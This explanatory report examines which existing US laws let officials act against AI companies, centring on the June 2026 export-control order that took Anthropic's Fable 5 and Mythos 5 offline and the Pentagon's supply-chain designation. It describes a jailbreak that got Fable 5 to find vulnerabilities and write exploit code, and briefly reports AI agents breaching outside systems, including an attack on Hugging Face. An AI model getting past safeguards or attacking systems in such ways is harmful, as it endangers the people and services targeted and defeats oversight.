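# Existing US legal powers over AI companies and Trump's September 2026 claim that they suffice

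## What did Trump say, and what would make it true?

The United States has no general federal statute on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Federal officials deal with AI companies through laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control, defence supply, computer crime, consumer protection and competition. Some of those laws are more than seventy years old. In September 2026, it became a national political question whether they are enough for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The heads of several leading AI companies asked the government for new rules, and President Donald Trump replied that it already had "tremendous" power over the companies.

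### The posts of 14 September

Trump replied in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social media platform. He wrote that the only "control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" is "a STRONG AND SMART ...", and that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, gave Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as his example, and promised to continue. Jackson and Rozen (2026) reported all these remarks for Reuters in *Trump dismisses AI safety alarm*. Neither their article nor ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Trump citing a statute, an agency or a court case.

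The closest thing to evidence in Trump's posts is his example of Anthropic. The Associated Press connected the boast with the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a security risk and a temporary government ban on one of its advanced models. Both were real uses of federal power against an AI company, so Trump had some basis for saying such power exists. But *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026), published in Fortune, notes that a judge later ruled the Pentagon's label illegal, so the record is mixed even on his chosen example.

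There is also some tension between the posts, because safety depends on who holds the office if the president is the only guardrail, but on what Congress has enacted if the guardrail is criminal and regulatory power. In practice, a president needs legal authority to act against a private company, and a law does little until an official decides to use it. Trump wrote the same day that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", which raises doubt about how readily his officials would use their powers against that danger. The doubt is not conclusive, though, since his administration did move against Anthropic.

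### What the companies had asked for

Trump was responding to alarm that had built up over less than a week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies in a public post of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), publicly supported him. According to MercoPress' *Trump rejects calls to regulate AI and targets Anthropic's CEO* (2026), Hubinger put the probability of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%.

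Amodei (2026) followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and he feared this could outrun developers' ability to understand and control the results. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet. The essay's case for slowing down relies heavily on that forecast, which is his own judgement about a trend.

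He did not propose a halt. "Pacing", as he used the word, means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He set out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
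2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Each step raises a different legal issue. To make evaluators compulsory, the government would need the power to force companies to give them access. The law may forbid competitors from coordinating, and Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within a week, Ma reported, a group of AI subscribers had sued the companies under antitrust law over the slowdown. A president can begin talks with Beijing without Congress, and the White House did so. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded it for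 setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within hours. Altman wrote that the companies would need the government's help "for international coordination", whereas Amodei also wanted domestic rules requiring independent audits. Amodei already supported regulation in June, when Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside an essay he had published.

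The administration first asked why companies would want this. Vice President JD Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about AI firms "begging the government to regulate them". Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto "czar" and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, argued that the companies were partly protecting themselves from product liability claims, which are lawsuits by people harmed by faulty products. He added that China was unlikely to join any global agreement. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported for Axios that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

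Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic and OpenAI both had stock market flotations pending, and a large company can often afford the cost of regulation more easily than a small one. But a company can have selfish reasons for saying that the law has a gap and still be right. Sacks's remark about liability is more interesting than the rest because it is partly a claim about existing law. If fear of private lawsuits was already pushing the companies to slow down, then Trump left out a source of legal pressure when he wrote only of criminal and regulatory power.

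### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's position changed several times between September and November. On 13 September, the day before the posts, he acknowledged a need for some regulation without describing any, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In the posts, the only guardrail he offered was the president. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force of his first term, and promised a new AI czar. He was still calling the fears a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). According to Ma, he suggested that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad behaviour.

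Trump came closest to giving legal detail at the United Nations on 22 September, when he said, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." The White House had eventually named a department, but the Reuters report of his remarks, *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed* (Rozen and Slattery, 2026), mentions no law that the department's lawyers would use. The choice of department is also odd because, in his favourite example, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models and the Pentagon applied the security label.

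A week later the administration chose a method that used no legal power. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord overlaps with Amodei's first step, but officials cannot enforce a moral obligation if a signatory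 withdraws.

In November Trump sounded more open, saying in an interview, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States behind. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) interpreted this as a shift. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) reported in *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026) that he was also willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, but judged it unclear how far his openness went. It also reported that the investor Michael Burry argued Trump opposed a slowdown because he could not withstand the economic collapse that would follow.

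Most of these statements are consistent with each other if the guardrails Trump would accept are light or voluntary, like the accord, and the new regulations he opposed in September are mandatory. Trump has not made that distinction himself, and his September claim about existing power remains his most specific statement on the law.

### What a legal power consists of

"Criminal and regulatory power" covers several tools that work differently. Nearly all of them begin with a statute, a law passed by Congress. A statute can forbid conduct directly, or it can give the president or an agency a defined power, called statutory authority. An official cannot lawfully order a private company to do anything without such authority or a power that comes from the Constitution.

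An executive order does not get around this, because it is a presidential instruction to federal agencies about how to use powers they already have. In June 2026, the Executive Office of the President issued *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) describes the order's main device as a voluntary process in which the government reviews the national security risks of advanced AI systems before their public release. Trump could tell agencies to offer that review just by signing an order, but he would have needed authority from a statute to make a developer take part. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office, and his own fuller order came more than 16 months later.

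Agency rules, also called regulations, go further, because they bind companies much as a statute does where Congress has delegated the power to make them. The ordinary procedure is slow. The agency must publish a draft, take public comments, respond to the important ones and then defend the final rule against anyone who sues. Congress has exempted some fields, including export control, from most of these steps, so agencies in those fields can move much faster.

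A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Licensing is a strong tool for regulating a dangerous product because the company must get approval before it goes ahead, and the agency can refuse or attach conditions. However, a licensing power covers only the activity that the statute names. A company that needs a licence to send a model abroad does not necessarily need one to train the model at home.

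Civil enforcement usually starts after something has gone wrong. An agency, or the Justice Department on its behalf, accuses a company of breaking a statute or rule and generally has to show that the company more likely than not did so. The company may have to pay penalties or change its practices, but nobody goes to prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something. A judge can issue one before the worst harm occurs if officials learn of the danger early and the judge agrees that the conduct is probably unlawful.

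The Justice Department brings federal prosecutions, which carry the heaviest penalties, including prison for individuals, but are also the hardest cases to bring. Prosecutors must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. For most crimes, that includes proving the defendant's state of mind (mens rea), such as intent or knowledge, and carelessness alone is often not enough. A criminal law may still prevent harm by scaring executives into being careful, but only if they can tell in advance what it forbids.

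### Three claims in one sentence

Trump's sentence about criminal and regulatory power, read as an answer to Amodei, contains three claims that could each be true or false on their own.

The easiest version of the claim to defend is that **some power exists**. It is true if at least one statute lets federal officials restrict or punish an AI company for something it does with a frontier model, and if courts would uphold that use. The restrictions on Anthropic support this version, but a power that officials assert does not count if a judge then rejects it.

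**The power can stop a dangerous model in time.** Officials would have to know about the danger, hold a power that applies at that stage of the model's life, and act before the harm. The events behind the September alarm suggest that this would be hard. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record that AI companies had disclosed agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. The recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei happens largely through internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model before or without any public release. A power that depends on a sale, an export or a completed crime could therefore apply too late, even if it is legally valid.

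**The power makes new law unnecessary.** One way to test this claim is to check whether officials could already order the measures that advocates of legislation want. Amodei's November essay proposes five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. If existing statutes let the government require all five, a new one would add little beyond clarity. Otherwise, the decision is up to Congress, where Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, as Lau and colleagues report.

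Trump has more often argued for leaving the law alone on the grounds that regulation would hand China the lead in AI. That could persuade even someone who thinks the existing powers have many gaps. But it is an argument for tolerating those gaps, and we can't tell whether doing so is worthwhile by reading the statutes.

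## How did export-control law take two Anthropic models offline?

The temporary federal ban that the Associated Press connected with Trump's remark about Amodei was an export-control order issued by the Commerce Department in June 2026. It is the most likely precedent for Trump's boast, although he did not name it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as the first known federal use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce acted three days after the models' release, without going to court or asking Congress, and Anthropic obeyed the same evening. Commerce withdrew the order eighteen days later, and no court is reported to have ruled on whether it was lawful. The episode shows that officials can get a developer to switch off a frontier model, but it is much less certain that they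 had the authority to do so.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. One of the main safeguards against the public using those abilities was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation with Fable 5 and block requests that look like hacking.

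Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. He wrote that the company must now apply for a licence before sending either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that a customer that later sued over the order alleged Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

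Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic turned them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

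A developer that already knew its users' nationalities could have complied with the same letter and kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider controls based on nationality. If they adopt such controls, a second order like Lutnick's would be much less effective as a way to shut down a model in an emergency, because the model would stay online for anyone with a US passport or green card.

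Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then held "intense, daily talks", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

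Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

The order may also have influenced other companies. On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had asked for that limit. There are no reports of an export-control letter to OpenAI, but after 12 June the company knew that Commerce was prepared to send one.

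### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic reacted.

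David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and called the export control a reluctant last resort. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

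Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted to something minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were simple and already known. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

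Sacks complained mostly about the company's response to a proven bypass, while Anthropic argued mostly that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, so they could both be right. Anthropic has the better public evidence about the danger, because it named the models it had compared and the government has published no tests. But Anthropic was judging its own product with a great deal of money at stake, and its first statement left out the exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June.

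Anthropic's one technical change to get Fable 5 back was to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extremely strong, it is harder to see why the danger called for a worldwide ban.

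The company also made several promises about future models:

- It will give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

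Separately, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion.

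Anthropic presented some of the promises as continuing nearly two years of cooperation with the government, so the order did not produce all of them. But when Lutnick eased the restrictions, he cited the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He had used control over exports to gain influence over how a company releases its models in the US, which export law does not directly regulate. This is probably the best evidence for Trump's view that existing powers let the government do more in practice than the law states.

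### From the statute to the letter

Lutnick's order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). This statute covers "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Commerce applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations are older than ECRA, which gave them a permanent legal basis, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018).

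BIS can require a licence in two main ways. It can put a type of item on the Commerce Control List, so that anyone sending it to certain countries needs a licence. It can also leave the item off the list and restrict particular uses or users, such as a foreign weapons programme.

The list would have been the more natural place for a frontier model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule included an entry for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* calls the June order a remarkable contrast with that hands-off approach. The administration had rescinded a published rule with general criteria, and a year later it needed a substitute at short notice.

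BIS instead used an "is informed" letter, a non-public notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement applies at once, with no draft rule or public comment. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and often followed them with public restrictions. But Just Security found the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

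A letter of this kind must rest on a more specific power, and Lutnick cited two.

The first was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Its general prohibition applies when a company knows that an item is intended for military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. A second paragraph lets BIS impose a licence requirement by notice if it sees an unacceptable risk of such use. Such a notice applies whether or not the company knows of the use, so Commerce did not have to show that Anthropic knew any of its customers was a spy agency.

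Even so, the rule fits the order badly. It concerns the military intelligence services of a few countries, while Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not say which military-intelligence use he had in mind. Commerce could answer that a Chinese or Russian officer can open an account under a false name from anywhere, so a ban limited to a few countries might be useless for an online service. Lutnick's later letter mentioned "diversion risks", which suggests that he had this in mind. But the same reasoning would turn a rule about a few countries into a worldwide one for almost any product sold online, and BIS probably did not write the rule for that purpose.

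The other power was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It requires Commerce to control such technologies once the government has identified them, and it allows interim controls, including by informing a company that it needs a licence. This wording supports the use of a letter, but the identification is supposed to come from a regular process involving several departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page lists foreign availability among the factors that officials assess. If a Chinese model could already do what worried Commerce about Fable 5, an ordinary assessment would have had to consider that.

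In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked on 18 June whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip it. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. A published rule would normally answer most of these questions in advance. Anthropic had no criteria to work towards while its models were offline, and other developers could not tell whether their models would be next.

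### Is using a model remotely an export?

Even if Commerce had the authority to control the models themselves, it would still have to show that Anthropic exports a model whenever a foreigner uses it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover "the mere usage" of AI.

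Under the EAR, a company can export by sending or taking an item out of the United States, or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country. The second is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. The following example illustrates both rules with a Canadian who is first an engineer at Anthropic, then an ordinary user, and finally a user who gets hold of attack code.

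**The engineer handles the weights.** The Canadian works in San Francisco on a temporary visa and can copy or inspect the weights of Fable 5. Anyone who has those weights and the model's architecture has a working model. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. If so, Anthropic would be exporting to Canada by giving the engineer access, even if the file never left the building. Without Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would probably not have needed a licence, because model weights were not on the control list and Canada is not one of the countries in § 744.22. Even this case, the easiest, therefore depends on whether a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia can justify requiring a licence for a Canadian.

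A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government, and that over time it would make foreign talent harder to recruit. For the same reason, it would give Commerce considerable leverage over a developer's internal work, at least at a company that relies heavily on foreign researchers, though it would not stop American employees from training or running the model.

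**The user sends a prompt.** Now the Canadian is at home in Toronto, types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply. The weights stay on a server, and the user never sees them, the architecture or the source code. (If Anthropic or a cloud provider had copied the weights to a data centre in Canada, that copying would itself be an export, but then the export would be the copy and not the conversation.) Harvard Law Review gives three reasons to doubt that a reply amounts to a release of the model:

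1. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and merely potential access does not count.
2. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and a hosted model works in much the same way.
3. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but leaves out object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, and the rule leaves it out anyway.

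Commerce's best reply would probably be distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough replies can reproduce much of what a model can do, users do seem to receive some of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with the object-code comparison, arguing that if the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a controlled release, it should not make a chatbot one either.

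That answer is fairly strong, though the comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program from its object code. A better objection may be that distillation takes a great many queries. The risk of distillation could justify limiting bulk use by foreign customers, but it does little to justify banning a lawyer's assistant in Toronto from asking one question. The reported reason for the order was also a jailbreak, not distillation.

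**The user receives attack code.** Finally, suppose that the Canadian gets past the safeguards and Fable 5 writes a working program for breaking into a computer. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that this definition arguably covers some of a model's outputs. His theory avoids the argument about release, since the user obviously receives the answer.

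But Lutnick's letter was about the models. It did not mention outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that banning access because a model might later produce something dangerous looks, again, like a control on potential access. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so weak that only a complete ban on foreign use could stop controlled information from getting out. The legal question would then depend on the factual dispute about the jailbreak, where the public evidence favours Anthropic. The theory also would not cover an American who obtained the same code in Ohio, because nothing would have been exported.

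### How far apart the legal readings are

Rozenshtein is the most prominent commentator to have called the government's legal authority "plausible", but his view is closer than that word suggests to the Harvard Law Review essay, which is the most detailed case against it. He published on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg printed the letter, so he had to guess which rules Lutnick had used. By "plausible" he meant that an order of this kind might fit within export law. He thought it "far from clear" that remote use was an export, and he noted that the law had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. The essay could draw on the letter itself, and Lutnick's choice of § 744.22 made the government's position look weaker.

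Harvard Law Review also raises the exception for published software in 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, under which the EAR do not apply to software already widely available to the public. The essay calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. However, this argument is hard to reconcile with the objection about release, because Anthropic would be saying both that users never receive the model and that it has published the model to everyone. A lawyer can make both arguments as alternatives, but the objection about release seems much better, since Anthropic keeps the weights secret.

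The exception matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once a developer has published the weights without restriction, they are probably no longer subject to the EAR. Export control would then restrict companies that keep their models on their own servers more tightly than those that give them away, even though nobody can recall a downloaded model if it proves dangerous.

Another part of Commerce's own rules might have fit better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), which introduced the military-intelligence controls, also restricted certain activities of Americans in support of those uses. A restriction on activities could cover a service without any argument over whether an item has left the country. But this restriction is also tied to military intelligence, so it would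 support cutting off a suspected Chinese intelligence unit, not all non-Americans. The sanctions power in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is not an obvious replacement either, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials".

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network, but it had not become law when Lutnick wrote his letter. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that the House did not think existing law covered remote use. This is reasonable but not decisive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. The bill would also solve only part of the problem, because it would apply only to controlled technology, and no entry on the control list covered frontier models.

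Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block a model. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to stop the deployment of a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it wanted the government to have such a power, exercised through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Some observers suspected that the order was partly political, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions. Export law did not require Commerce to publish any criteria, and without them the suspicion is hard to test.

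### The cost of refusing, and the limits on going to court

ECRA's penalties help explain why Anthropic complied within hours of receiving an order that it thought was wrong. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4819, wilfully breaking the export rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil penalties, even for violations that were not wilful. The maximum per violation is $300,000, which the department raises for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Commerce can also revoke a company's export licences and ban it from exporting.

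If remote use is an export, each foreign customer Anthropic kept serving might have counted as a separate violation. An executive who had read Lutnick's letter would also have struggled to claim ignorance of the requirement.

The other option was to sue, but ECRA makes that difficult too. People who challenge a federal agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts decisions under ECRA from most of the APA, including its sections on judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that Commerce acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it.

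The second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend Commerce's export restrictions on it. The court refused because the company had not shown that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

This standard weakens objections to the June order that rest on how BIS has interpreted its own regulations, as much of the argument about "release" does. A judge could find Commerce's new reading strained and still decide that it did not violate a clear command from Congress. The better arguments would come from ECRA itself, which also uses "release" in its definition of an export and requires the government to identify an emerging technology before controlling it under § 4817. Even these might fail if the judge thought the wording left Commerce some discretion. The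 order could therefore survive in court even if it rests on a poor reading of export law, which would support Trump's claim about "tremendous" power.

### Legion Legaltech v. United States

The reported court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California. The company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it was building Fable 5 into its products. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in the district court in Washington, saying that losing the model had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business.

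Legion argues that the order exceeds ECRA and IEEPA and violates the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its main argument is that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. It also says Fable's answers are informational materials, which the sanctions law protects. The company asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. Its APA claim has to overcome § 4821, so the argument that Commerce exceeded ECRA is probably more important.

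Anthropic did not join the suit. It was already fighting the Pentagon's label in court, had confidentially filed to go public, and wanted its models back online as soon as possible. When reporters asked about Legion's case, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it to resolve the matter.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling or dismissal has been reported. The withdrawal makes a ruling less likely, because federal courts generally do not decide disputes that are already over. Legion could argue that Commerce may issue a similar order again, and could cite Lutnick's statement in the 26 June letter that he could adjust the requirements later to support this. If the court rejects that argument, the next developer to receive such an order will have to choose between obeying and risking prosecution without knowing whether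 the first order was legal.

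## What can defence, procurement and emergency laws compel?

The export order of June 2026 was the second major federal action against Anthropic that year. In February, during a dispute over how the military could use the company's Claude models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use one law to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon on his terms. He then used two others to stop the Pentagon from buying from it. These laws and the president's emergency economic powers are plausible sources of the "tremendous" power that Trump claimed. They can cost a developer billions of dollars, and one of them may let officials demand a working model. Officials would find it much harder to use any of them to stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States.

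### The dispute over Claude's military uses

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but banned, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons kill without a human making the decision.

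In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

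Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out but, as in his September posts, did not name a law.

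A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### What a supply-chain designation can order

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law applies when an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system, such as one for intelligence, military command or weapons. The defence secretary may then exclude the supplier from contracts for those systems.

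He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to committees of Congress. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, was enacted in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets the head of any agency exclude a supplier from that agency's technology purchases. It defines supply-chain risk more loosely, referring to "any person" instead of an adversary and adding "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" to the list of harmful acts. An agency normally has to notify the company and hear its response before acting, but it can postpone these steps when national security is urgent, as Hegseth did. The company then has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal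 appeals court in Washington, to review the exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

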